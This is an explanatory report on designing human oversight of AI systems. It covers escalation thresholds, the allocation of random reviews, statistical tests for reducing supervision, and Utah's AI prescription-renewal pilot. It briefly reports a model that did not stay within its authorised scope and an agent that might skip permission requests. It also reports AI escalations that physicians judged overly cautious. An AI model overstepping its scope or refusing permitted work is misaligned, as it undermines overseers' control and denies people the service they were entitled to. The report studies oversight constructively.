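Even with plenty of data, a rule for sending questions to people may improve accuracy very little. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and detecting deception, along with the correct answers, 20 responses per question from GPT-5-mini, and answers from more than 420 people recruited online. They left out one set of questions that was too easy for the AI and used 40% of the rest to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds. On the other 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority vote 49.9%. The best rule for routing questions between the AI and people reached 69.3%.

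Part of the reason is that people could correct few of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%. The rules captured very little of even that possible gain, because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than a coin toss for finding errors. Yet people and the AI noticed different things on those questions; in one set, people recognised manipulative social behaviour while the AI caught technical threats.

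Xu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is getting decisions to people when it matters and helping them catch the AI's mistakes. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers did not solve the problem of catching mistakes. On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing both answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

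The conclusion fits the other evidence, but the study is a limited test of it. It used non-experts and only one AI model, and its sample was far too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points. Specialists would probably have corrected more of the AI's errors, which would make good routing more valuable. For the referral clinic, the result is mainly a warning against relying on confidence alone, because the researchers had over 600 questions with known answers to tune their rules on and still gained almost nothing.

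### Why the AI should not be the only one to decide when to ask

Telling an AI agent to ask whenever it is unsure may not be enough. *Act or Escalate?* observes that every action an agent takes already involves a decision not to ask, and it describes a way to test those decisions. Testers group questions by how often the agent gets them right and find the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, that accuracy should be 98%. An agent that escalates half the time at 70% accuracy is behaving as if an error cost only about three times as much as a review. The clinic could run this test on a disease with known answers, though the agent might behave differently on the new one.

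An agent can also fail to ask because it doesn't notice that there is a question. In another of Xu and colleagues' tests, the AI split each problem into smaller parts and sent people the parts it was unsure about. It got none of the deception questions right. It divided a conversation into its surface topics, such as gardening advice, and never separately asked whether the other AI in the conversation was deceiving anyone. In the clinic, an AI that does not consider travel will not ask a specialist about it.

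The clinic also cannot assume that an agent will stay within its instructions. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A model that oversteps its scope may also skip the request for permission meant to keep it within that scope.

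Software outside the agent should therefore enforce the fixed triggers. If a specialist must approve closing a file, the AI's account should have no permission to close one. Operator, OpenAI's earlier agent for using websites, could hand control back to the user when it met a problem it couldn't solve, and OpenAI also required human involvement for higher-risk actions, according to Shivam. Handing back control depends on the agent recognising that it is stuck, but a rule for higher-risk actions can depend on the action alone. The agent's requests for help are still useful, as long as nobody assumes that all is well when it makes none.

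Long tasks need a rule for the whole task as well as for each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 1% chance of making a serious error at each. The risk at each step is below the 2% threshold, so the agent never calls a person, but the chance of at least one serious error over the whole task is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The clinic could add a check at the end, or before the first step that nobody can undo.

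### Handing over the case

An escalation is useful only if the person who receives it can make the decision. In the invented clinic, the message about the six-year-old might state that the patient is outside the adults-only scope and that the AI has ordered one blood test and contacted nobody. It might also state that the specialist must choose by 5 p.m. on Thursday between a referral and a repeat test, and what will happen if nobody replies. It should link to the original notes and test results, because an AI's summary may leave out the detail that made the case unusual. The AI's recommendation can stay hidden until the specialist has recorded an opinion.

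The specialist also needs to know what the AI has already done. If an agent stops after cancelling a patient's old appointment but before booking a new one, leaving things as they are would harm the patient.

Each handover exposes information to another person, as Meta found when it tested a "human concierge" for Muse, its personal AI agent, in September 2026. Muse could phone businesses for its users, but some businesses refused to talk to it. One employee said an insurance company kept hanging up, according to Financial Express' *Why are Meta employees concerned about Muse's phone calls?* Meta then let contractors make some of the calls for half its employees, who could opt out. According to an internal post, human callers had a success rate of 95% to 98% in some tests, and the AI's rate was lower, though the post gave no figure for it.

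Employees worried that a single software bug could reveal private information to the callers, and one said a transcript showed a contractor making a racist reference during a call about his bill. The Business Times' *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports that a Meta vice-president called starting without proper disclosure "a miss" and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson said employee feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

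These contractors were completing tasks for the AI, not checking its judgement, but oversight raises the same privacy problem. Reviewers need enough information to make good decisions, but full access shows them things the task doesn't require. The clinic can set access by role. A specialist needs the child's scans and travel history but not the family's payment details, while someone who only books the appointment needs a name and a time. Patients should know before they use the service that a person may see their records.

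The clinic should also log who completed each case. According to media estimates, people did about 70% of the tasks handled by M, an assistant that Facebook tested about ten years before Muse. If the clinic counted cases that people completed as the AI's successes, it would overstate the AI's track record and might reduce supervision as a result.

Finally, the rules must specify what happens if nobody answers. Suppose each specialist on call responds in time to 90% of requests. Of 200 escalations a month, 20 would go unanswered with one specialist on call, but only 2 with a second as backup, if the two are unavailable at unrelated times. But a surge of patients would keep both busy at once, so the clinic needs a default that doesn't depend on either. For the six-year-old, the AI's recommendation would stay on hold, and at the deadline the case would pass to the child's own doctor, with a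 note that no specialist had reviewed it.

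## Dividing limited review time among many new tasks

Escalation rules pick out patients who seem to need a specialist, so that reviews can correct individual mistakes. The referral clinic also needs some of its 200 monthly reviews to measure how often the AI is wrong and to produce examples that could train it to do better. All three uses take up the same specialists' time, and each is best served by reviewing different patients.

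### Why some reviews must be random

Suppose the clinic's triggers flag 200 of the month's 1,000 patients. The AI is wrong about 30% of the flagged patients and 5% of the other 800, so it makes 60 errors among the flagged patients and 40 among the rest. If the specialists recognise every error in the cases they review, they correct 60 errors by reviewing only the flagged patients and about 20 by reviewing 200 patients at random. Reviewing the flagged patients therefore protects more of this month's patients.

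The flagged cases are a poor guide to the AI's overall performance, though. Using them alone, the clinic would estimate the error rate at 30% when it is 10%, and would learn nothing about the other 800 patients.

A mixture works better. The clinic could review 150 flagged patients and 50 of the others, chosen at random within each group. The specialists would then correct 47 or 48 errors on average, more than twice as many as if all 200 reviews were random. To estimate the error rate, the clinic would count each flagged patient reviewed as 1.33 patients (200/150) and each of the others reviewed as 16 (800/50). On average this gives the true rate of 10%. The estimate would be slightly less precise than with fully random review, typically off by about 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.9, because a single error among the 50 adds 1.6 points.

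Random selection can give patients different chances of review, as long as the clinic knows each patient's chance and none is zero. If specialists pick a few ordinary-looking patients themselves, the clinic doesn't know how many patients each one should represent.

Training works best with cases that add something new. After thirty patients with the same rash, another one will probably teach the AI little, although a wrong recommendation would hurt that patient just as much. A review meant to correct a recommendation has to happen before the recommendation takes effect, while a review meant to measure the AI's performance can wait for a confirmatory test. One review can often serve several purposes, but the clinic shouldn't test the AI on the same patients it used for training.

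### Choosing cases to train the AI

In active learning, software chooses which cases people should label with an answer. It trains a model on the few labelled cases, ranks the rest by how much their answers would probably help, asks an expert about the top ones, and trains the model again. It commonly chooses the cases to which the model gives a probability closest to 50%. Kobayashi, Wakabayashi and Morishima note in *Human+AI Crowd Task Assignment Considering Result Quality Requirements* (2021) that the order of labelling significantly affects how good the AI becomes.

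Active learning has a cold-start problem on a new task, because the software uses a model to choose useful cases for labeling, and that model can't choose well until it has been trained on useful cases. Suppose that among the first 20 patients the specialists label, everyone with a cough needs a referral and nobody else does. Some patients with the disease have a rash but no cough, and none of them is among the 20. The model might then give patients with only a rash a 3% chance of needing a referral. Because the software selects patients whose chance is close to 50%, it would never select these patients for labeling, and the mistake would remain.

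Beginning with varied cases is therefore safer. If 5% of patients have only the rash and the clinic labels 20 patients at random, there is about a 36% chance that it will miss them all (0.95²⁰). The clinic can reduce that risk by sorting patients into 20 groups with similar measurements and labelling one from each, provided the measurements separate these patients from the rest. Labelling a few randomly chosen patients in every later round gives the clinic further chances to find what the model has missed.

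Experts can help choose the cases as well as label them. In 2016 the computer scientist Andreas Holzinger argued that medicine often deals with small data sets or rare events, so automatic methods have too few training examples, and that a person involved in the learning can help by selecting samples. A specialist might pick out a patient with a rash because the rash suggests damaged blood vessels, long before a model has enough examples to find the connection. But nobody has tested the specialist's idea of what matters in a new disease, so the clinic should add the specialist's choices to a varied sample rather than replace the sample with them.

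Active learning doesn't show when the AI is good enough to work alone, so people must also label some randomly chosen cases as a test set. Kobayashi and colleagues object that the AI then usually takes over either all the remaining work or none of it, and they propose accepting its work in parts. They group cases by the AI's answer and have people label cases in random order. The AI takes over a group once a statistical test indicates that it is accurate enough there. The clinic might find that the AI is reliable when it recommends a referral but not when it advises against one, and move specialists to the second group.

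Each extra test is another chance to accept bad work. If each test is allowed a 5% chance of error, ten tests guarantee only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the accepted work is accurate enough. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also offer a version that tests all the accepted work together. Both versions count the AI as right when it agrees with people, which is a weak standard for a disease that people may also misjudge.

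### Estimating an average from a few human answers

Measurement requires randomly chosen cases, but the AI's predictions can reduce the number that people have to examine. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates an average by combining a few human answers with many AI predictions.

Suppose the clinic wants to know what share of its 1,000 patients need a referral. The AI recommends one for 30% of them. Specialists examine 100 patients drawn at random and find that 38 need a referral. The AI had recommended one for 32 of those 100, which is 6 percentage points too low, so the clinic adds 6 points to the overall 30% and estimates that 36% of its patients need one.

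The specialists' answers alone would have given 38%. The two estimates differ because the AI recommended referral for 32% of the sample but only 30% of all patients, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly more sick people than usual. This adjustment helps only if the AI's answers tend to rise and fall with the specialists'. Otherwise, the gap between 32% and 30% is noise, and adjusting for it makes the estimate worse. A later version, PPI++, can apply just part of the adjustment:

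estimate = human average + λ × (AI average for everyone − AI average for the sample)

The estimate is 36% with λ = 1, 37% with λ = 0.5, and 38% with λ = 0, where the clinic ignores the AI. The best λ is the covariance of the human and AI answers (a measure of how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the AI answers, limited to between 0 and 1.

The clinic can estimate the AI's error rate in the same way. A second model predicts, for every patient, whether the AI's recommendation is wrong, and specialists check a random sample. The specialists' answers correct the second model's bias, so its predictions don't have to be right on average.

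### How much work is left for people

Some tasks need many human answers even with the AI's help, and others need few. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, measure this with a quantity they call rectification difficulty, or A. It is the variation in human answers that remains after using the AI's predictions as well as possible:

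A = the smallest value of Var(human answer − λ × AI answer) for any λ from 0 to 1

When AI predictions are plentiful, the variance of the estimate is A/n, where n is the number of human answers. Halving A therefore halves the number of answers needed for the same precision.

For a yes-or-no question, the variance of human answers is highest, at 0.25, when half of them are yes. In that case, if the AI's answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the human answers and the best λ is within its limits, A is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.09. If the AI's answers are unrelated to the human ones, A stays at 0.25.

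Accuracy is a poor substitute for A. If 5% of patients need a referral, an AI that never recommends one is right 95% of the time. But because its answers never vary, specialists can't use them to tell whether a sample is sicker than usual, and have to examine as many patients as they would without the AI. An AI that overestimates every patient's risk by exactly 20 points is never right, but specialists can correct it using only a few human answers.

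Ye and Yoganarasimhan found the same mismatch in a survey where a language model predicted each person's answers from that person's profile. Anchoring questions ranked fourth of 14 question types for the model's accuracy, but its answers to them barely reduced the variance. Across all 68 questions, applying the full adjustment (λ = 1) would have raised the average variance from 0.110 to 0.123.

People's inconsistency also contributes to A. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) reports that when the same people answered these questions twice, their two sets of answers agreed by only about 82% on average. No AI can remove that kind of variation. In the clinic, a specialist who judges similar patients differently from one day to the next would also raise A.

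### The square-root rule

The threshold in the escalation rules determines whether one case deserves a review. A clinic that measures several tasks also has to decide how many random cases to take from each. If w is the importance of a task, c is the cost of one human answer and A is known, the best number of answers is proportional to

√(w × A / c)

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule of this form for sampling in 1934. His rule uses the variation in the answers, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan replace with A.

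Suppose the clinic's AI performs three tasks for the new disease, which are equally important and take equally long to check. For each task, the correct answer is yes in half of the cases. The clinic can collect 200 specialist answers in total.

| Task | Correlation of AI and specialist answers | A | Answers under an even split | Answers under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading chest scans | 0.92 | 0.04 | about 67 | 40 |
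| Recommending a referral | 0.80 | 0.09 | about 67 | 60 |
| Noticing that a patient is getting worse | 0 | 0.25 | about 67 | 100 |

The square roots of A are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the tasks get 20%, 30% and 50% of the answers. The summed variance is 0.04/40 + 0.09/60 + 0.25/100 = 0.0050, compared with 0.0057 for the even split. The even split would need 228 answers to reach the same variance. Most of the benefit goes to noticing that a patient is getting worse, where the typical error of the estimate falls from 6.1 to 5.0 percentage points. For chest scans, it rises from 2.4 to 3.2 points.

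The split uses the square root of A because extra answers bring diminishing returns. One more answer reduces a task's variance by roughly A/n². At 40, 60 and 100 answers, this reduction is 0.000025 for every task, so moving an answer from one task to another gains nothing. Dividing the answers in proportion to A itself would give the hardest task about 132 and chest scans only 21. The summed variance would then be 0.0057, the same as with the even split.

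Importance and cost also affect each task's share through their square roots. If chest scans were four times as important as each of the other tasks, their share relative to those tasks would double, and the split would be about 67, 50 and 83.

### Predicting the difficulty from earlier tasks

For a new task, nobody knows A in advance, because it depends on how human and AI answers vary together. A pilot that collects a few answers first can estimate A, but it can be wasteful. In one of Ye and Yoganarasimhan's tests, with a budget of 2,000 answers for 68 questions, a pilot of 10 answers per question used a third of the budget and gave such noisy estimates of A that the final error was 4.6% higher than with an even split and no AI. A pilot of 20 answers per question lowered the error by 8.7% but used two-thirds of the budget.

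They instead predict A from earlier surveys, so the new surveys need no pilot data. They calculate A for each old question from paired human and AI answers, then train a model to predict it from the question's wording and answer options. They apply the model to the new questions and use the square-root rule to divide the human answers among them. In tests on types of question left out of the training, they compared this method with an even split using human answers alone. It lowered the mean squared error (the average squared difference between estimates and true values) by 11.4% on the 68 behavioural economics questions and by 10.5% on 133 questions from a 2024 US election survey.

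Most of the gain came from moving human answers between questions. Correcting the AI's predictions while still dividing human answers evenly among questions lowered the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Knowing every A exactly would have lowered it by 14.5% and 17.1%. The AI helped least on some divisive topics in the election survey, such as the presidential vote, where it gave nearly the same answer for everyone.

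A bad prediction of A wastes human answers, but it does not bias the result if there are enough answers, because the final estimate uses only answers to the new questions. If every predicted A is between half and twice the true value, the variance is at most 12.5% higher than if A were known exactly. But in the three-task example, a 12.5% increase would raise the variance from 0.0050 to about 0.0056 and cancel nearly the whole gain.

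This approach needs a history of similar tasks, which a hospital group with dozens of earlier AI tasks might have but a clinic using its first AI does not. The history doesn't have to cover the same subject, since a model trained on the election survey still lowered the error on the behavioural questions by 9.6%. But both surveys had fixed answer options, so this result doesn't show that the pattern carries over from opinion questions to chest scans.

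### Learning the difficulty while reviewing

Ye and colleagues do without a history and learn A as the human answers arrive. They start with three answers for each task, estimate A, and choose the next task by calculating an index for each one:

index = w × (estimated A + bonus) / (c × n²)

Adding a bonus to the estimate of A gives an upper confidence bound, a deliberately high guess in case the first answers were misleading. The bonus is large when a task has few answers and shrinks as it gets more. The task with the highest index gets the next answer, and the calculation starts again.

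Without the bonus, reviewers could stop checking a task because its first few answers happened to match. If half of the correct answers are yes, the first three are all the same a quarter of the time. The estimated A is then zero, so the index is zero and the task never gets a fourth answer. Suppose instead that this task has a bonus of 0.10, while another has 20 answers, an estimated A of 0.09 and a bonus of 0.02. With equal importance and cost, the indexes are 0.10/3² ≈ 0.011 and 0.11/20² ≈ 0.0003, so reviewers check the task with three answers next.

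In a simulation with 100 tasks, the method matched the error of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On the same 68 survey questions that Ye and Yoganarasimhan used, it needed up to 4.5% fewer. In both comparisons, the even split also used the AI's predictions. Compared with an even split that used only human answers, the method needed up to 6.9% fewer answers on the survey. The possible gain was smaller on the real survey, since even a division based on the true values of A would have reduced the calculated variance by only about 10%.

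The even split was better when there were few answers. On the survey, it had lower error until the total reached about 1,650 answers, about 24 per question. The method did worse mainly because of yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to such a question were mostly the same, both the estimated average and the estimated A were too low or too extreme, and the method moved on before correcting the average.

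A clinic that can spare only 50 random reviews a month would get about 17 answers for each of three tasks, which is probably too few to start adjusting the split. But it knows each task's importance and cost from the beginning. It can assume an A of 0.25, the highest possible value, for every yes-or-no task and divide the reviews by importance and cost alone until each task has a few dozen answers. When Ye and colleagues varied importance, cost and difficulty together in constructed versions of the survey, their method's error was up to 40% lower than the even split's, a much larger gain than from differences in A alone.

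### What a good average can hide

Both methods improve estimates of averages, and neither is designed to catch a single dangerous error. Suppose the AI overlooks a fatal form of the disease that affects one patient in 500. A random sample of 100 patients has about an 82% chance of containing no such patient (0.998¹⁰⁰). Even if the sample contains one, the estimated error rate rises by only about one percentage point, and the clinic still doesn't know which of the unreviewed patients are in danger. The square-root rule may also assign more of the reviews to other tasks, because a task on which the AI is nearly always right tends to have a low A. Giving the task more importance adds random reviews but doesn't direct them to the right patients. The clinic needs triggers to do that, and it should set aside the reviews they require before dividing the rest.

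Researchers tested both methods on surveys, which aim to measure people's answers. A specialist's answer about a new disease, however, can be wrong. If specialists miss every mild case, prediction-powered inference will correct the AI's figure towards theirs and give a precise but wrong estimate. The clinic can avoid this by using the result of a confirmatory test as the human answer wherever one exists, and including the test's price in c.

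The methods also assume that the sampled patients and those who receive only an AI prediction come from the same population. If an outbreak moves from adults to children halfway through the month, the correction calculated from the adults may not fit the children. Ye and colleagues leave it to future research to handle populations and AI models that change during the work.

### Placing reviews within one long job

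If the clinic gives an AI agent a whole case, the clinic also has to decide when a specialist should review the agent's work. The agent might take a patient's history, order tests, compare possible diagnoses and write a treatment plan. If it doesn't ask about travel at the start, every later step may be based on an incomplete history.

Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, model a job with a fixed number of stages and a smaller number of reviews. The expected error of each new stage grows with the number of stages since the last review. Each review removes a fixed proportion of the error accumulated since the previous one, and reviews take more effort later in the job because the reviewer has to read a longer draft. Under these assumptions, the best schedule starts with reviews close together, and the gaps between them then stay the same or grow. Luo and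 Ding call this the nonuniformity principle.

Suppose a job has ten stages and three reviews, a review halves the error, the error of an unreviewed stage grows by 1 unit with each stage since the last review, and the effort of reading one stage counts as 0.7 units. Luo and Ding's procedure then places the reviews after stages 1, 4 and 8. The reviewer reads 13 stages' worth of work, counting repeats, compared with 18 for reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9. If reading took almost no effort, near-even spacing would be best. If the effort rose quickly enough, all three reviews would belong at the first three stages.

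The result therefore depends on later reviews taking more effort. A specialist who reads only what is new since the last review spends about the same effort on equal gaps early or late in the job, which removes the main reason to crowd reviews at the start. The model also treats all stages as equally important, whereas in medicine the last step may be the one that harms the patient. The principle doesn't determine how much work should follow the final review, and Luo and Ding suggest placing that review at the end of the job.

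Experiments on writing literature reviews and building web pages reportedly supported the principle. In the literature-review experiment, however, a language model played the human reviewer and used the published text as a guide to what the agent should write. A specialist facing a new disease has no such text and may not recognise an early mistake until test results reveal it. When an agent handles these patients, an early review of the history still takes little time, but the clinic should keep at least one review for after the results arrive and before any irreversible treatment.

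## Reducing supervision as evidence accumulates

Specialists can't review every case forever, and good results give them less reason to. Staged review starts with a person approving every case and reduces supervision each time the AI meets a condition the organisation set in advance. In the referral example, the AI would at first handle only the 200 patients a month that specialists can examine, and the other 800 would see their own doctors. The clinic has to decide how many good results would justify the next step.

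### What a clean record shows

Suppose the specialists check n recommendations and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, they see errors at 0.6 times the true rate, so the bound after n clean cases rises from 3/n to 3/(0.6 × n), or 5/n.

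| Cases without a detected error | Upper bound if reviewers catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.4% |

How many clean cases are enough depends on what an error costs. Under the escalation rule, a review pays only if the chance of an error is above c/(r × L), the review's cost divided by the catch rate times the loss from an error. The clinic can stop reviewing every case once the upper bound, 3/(r × n), falls below that threshold, which happens when

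n > 3 × L / c

The number of clean cases needed before reducing review does not depend on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Weaker reviewers make a clean record less convincing, but they also make each further review less valuable by the same factor. With a loss of 50 units per error and 1 unit per review, the clinic needs about 150 clean cases, which is less than a month's work. Patients who set off a fixed trigger would still go to a specialist.

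The bound depends on three assumptions. First, future patients must resemble those in the record. If the first 250 patients were all adults, the record gives no bound for children. Second, errors must be independent. If ten patients come from one family and the AI misreads the same inherited trait in all of them, they provide little more evidence than one patient. Third, the reviewers must be right when they approve an answer. Specialists who learned the same wrong rule as the AI will approve the errors that rule causes, however many patients they check.

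A rule that allows no errors also holds back many good systems. An AI that is wrong in 1% of cases has only a 22% chance of getting through 150 cases without an error, even though its error rate is half what the clinic can accept with perfect reviewers.

### Why repeated checks need a different test

After an early error, the clinic will want to collect more cases and try again. To show that the error rate is below 2%, it needs 149 cases with no errors, 236 with at most one, or 313 with at most two. If the clinic picks one of these plans beforehand, an AI with an error rate of exactly 2% has at most a 5% chance of passing. But if it tries the three plans in turn, that chance rises to about 9%, because the AI has three opportunities to pass by luck.

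A sequential test lets the clinic check the results after each case without raising the risk of a false pass. The statistician Abraham Wald developed such tests in the 1940s for inspecting wartime supplies. The clinic starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, for each correct recommendation and by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, for each error. Each factor is the probability of that result if the error rate were 0.5%, divided by its probability if the rate were 2%. The AI passes if the score reaches 20.

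If the true error rate is 2%, the score stays the same on average (0.98 × 1.015 + 0.02 × 0.25 ≈ 1), and if the rate is higher, the score tends to fall. A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. The wait is longer, however, because the AI needs 198 correct recommendations in a row instead of 149, and each error adds about 91 more.

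The clinic can also use a second model's scores to choose which cases people follow up. Suppose this model rates how likely each recommendation is to be wrong. Specialists review the 10% with the highest ratings and a random tenth of the rest, which makes 190 reviews for 1,000 patients. As in any weighted sample, an error among the lightly checked patients has to count ten times. One valid set of factors is:

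| What happens with a patient | Factor |
|---|---|
| Nobody finds an error, including when nobody reviews the case | 1.002 |
| A specialist finds an error in a highly rated case | 0.902 |
| A specialist finds an error in any other case | 0.002 |

The score again reaches 20 by luck at most 5% of the time if the error rate is 2% or more. Reaching 20 takes 1,500 patients without a detected error, and specialists would review about 285 of them. That is more reviews than the simpler test requires, but over half go to the patients most likely to need correction. An error that the second model flagged sets the AI back by about 52 patients, while one it did not flag sets the AI back by about 3,100, so the clinic would in effect have to start again. If the second model's ratings are useless, the test takes longer but remains valid, as long as the clinic sets each patient's chance of review before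 anyone knows the answer.

### Three phases for renewing prescriptions

Utah has used staged review for AI systems that do work normally reserved for licensed professionals. A 2024 law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to waive certain rules for companies that test AI under supervision. In October 2025, the office, the state's licensing division and the company Doctronic signed an agreement on prescription renewals. The service went live in January 2026.

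Doctronic's AI checks a patient's identity, reads a photograph of the old prescription or pill bottle, and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it must pass the patient to a physician. It is not allowed to start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled drugs.

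The phases appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed despite its being titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
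| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, every month |

Some press reports describe the phases differently from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement sets a total of 250 patients, with no quota for any class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to look at every decision in that phase and allows sampling only in the third.

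The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how cases are counted. The agreement's list of permitted drugs covers at least nine classes, so a quota of 250 for each class would have meant reviewing at least 2,250 prescriptions. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, physicians might see one or two patients per drug. If five of the 250 take a particular blood thinner and the AI handles all five correctly, its error rate for that drug could still be as high as 45%. The 1.2% bound for 250 error-free cases applies only to the average error rate across the mix of drugs those patients took.

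One advantage of counting patients is that it gives no extra weight to repeat renewals by the same person. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. These renewals share a medical history, so the AI may make the same mistake in all of them. For that reason, 250 renewals from 100 patients would be weaker evidence than 250 renewals from 250 patients.

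The agreement also names measures without setting pass marks. In the first phase, Doctronic reports how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. A higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean the AI is safer, since an AI that approved every request would score 100%.

Doctronic's main earlier evidence came from urgent care rather than renewals. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of cases. Two of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly involves recent complaints, but a renewal often depends on slow changes that the patient may not notice, such as declining kidney function.

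### What physicians' agreement measures

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They judged 31% of the escalations to be overly cautious.

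For every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about 6 or 7 that the first physician did not want to approve yet, and it sent about 9 to a physician unnecessarily. The state office welcomed this caution, writing that reducing it would eventually improve access to care, but "we aren't rushing to see that happen."

A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. If two physicians each independently asked for more information in 9% of cases, at least one would approve 99% of the renewals, but both would approve only 83%. Still, the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which shows that physicians often disagree with each other.

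The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, similarly reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That standard is reasonable if physicians are usually right and differ only over close calls, but it is less reassuring if they disagree because they have too little information to settle the question. Like AMIE's overseers, the reviewers relied on what the AI had gathered, so they could fail to notice a question it never asked.

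The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the pilot advances. Their judgements may still be right, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving a count. If it had included 250 requests, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals, and the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%.

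The seriousness of a disagreement matters as much as its frequency. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and none rated above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit to patients.

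After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase. The state requires the pilot to reach 250 patients and show consistent safety before the second phase can begin. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to 12 more. A slow first phase leaves less time for the later ones, which puts some pressure on everyone to move on before there is enough evidence.

### The licensing board's objection

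On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter carrying the names of 11 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that each refill calls for a clinical decision, because the physician may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or stop a drug that no longer works. Without that decision, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

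The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to examine the results with them.

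The reply answers the claim that patients were in immediate danger well, since a physician reviewed the AI's renewals before they reached the pharmacy. It answers the worry about outdated treatment less well. Each 90-day renewal can look sensible by itself, so reviewing them one at a time will not detect that a patient has gone two years without anyone asking whether the drug is still the right one. The pilot does require patients to see a clinician at intervals, but whether that is enough depends on how long the intervals are.

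Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) warns that physicians use expiring prescriptions as an occasion to bring patients in and check for other problems, and that automatic renewal removes that occasion. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Their recommendation applies to the later phases, where the case for caution is strongest.

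In May the state tightened the rules for some drugs without changing the phases. A memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and other drugs in its class. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting medicines before every refill, and any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. Patients taking these three drugs would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and further reviews twice a year. Long-term users of prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit after 60 days and then every quarter.

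This is better than supervising all 190 drugs equally, because a mistake with a blood thinner is more likely to kill than a mistake with an allergy tablet. The memo also notes that people who choose to use the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. If the first users are mostly healthy people who find the website convenient, their results may not hold for frailer patients who join later.

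### A gate with a number in it

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, which the state announced in October 2026, sets a clearer condition for reducing supervision. Nolla's app scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face and prescribes one of eight creams or gels. Unlike Doctronic, it can start a new treatment. HealthDay (2026) reports that a physician will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, then review those for the next 400 patients in weekly batches after they go out. After that, a physician will check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

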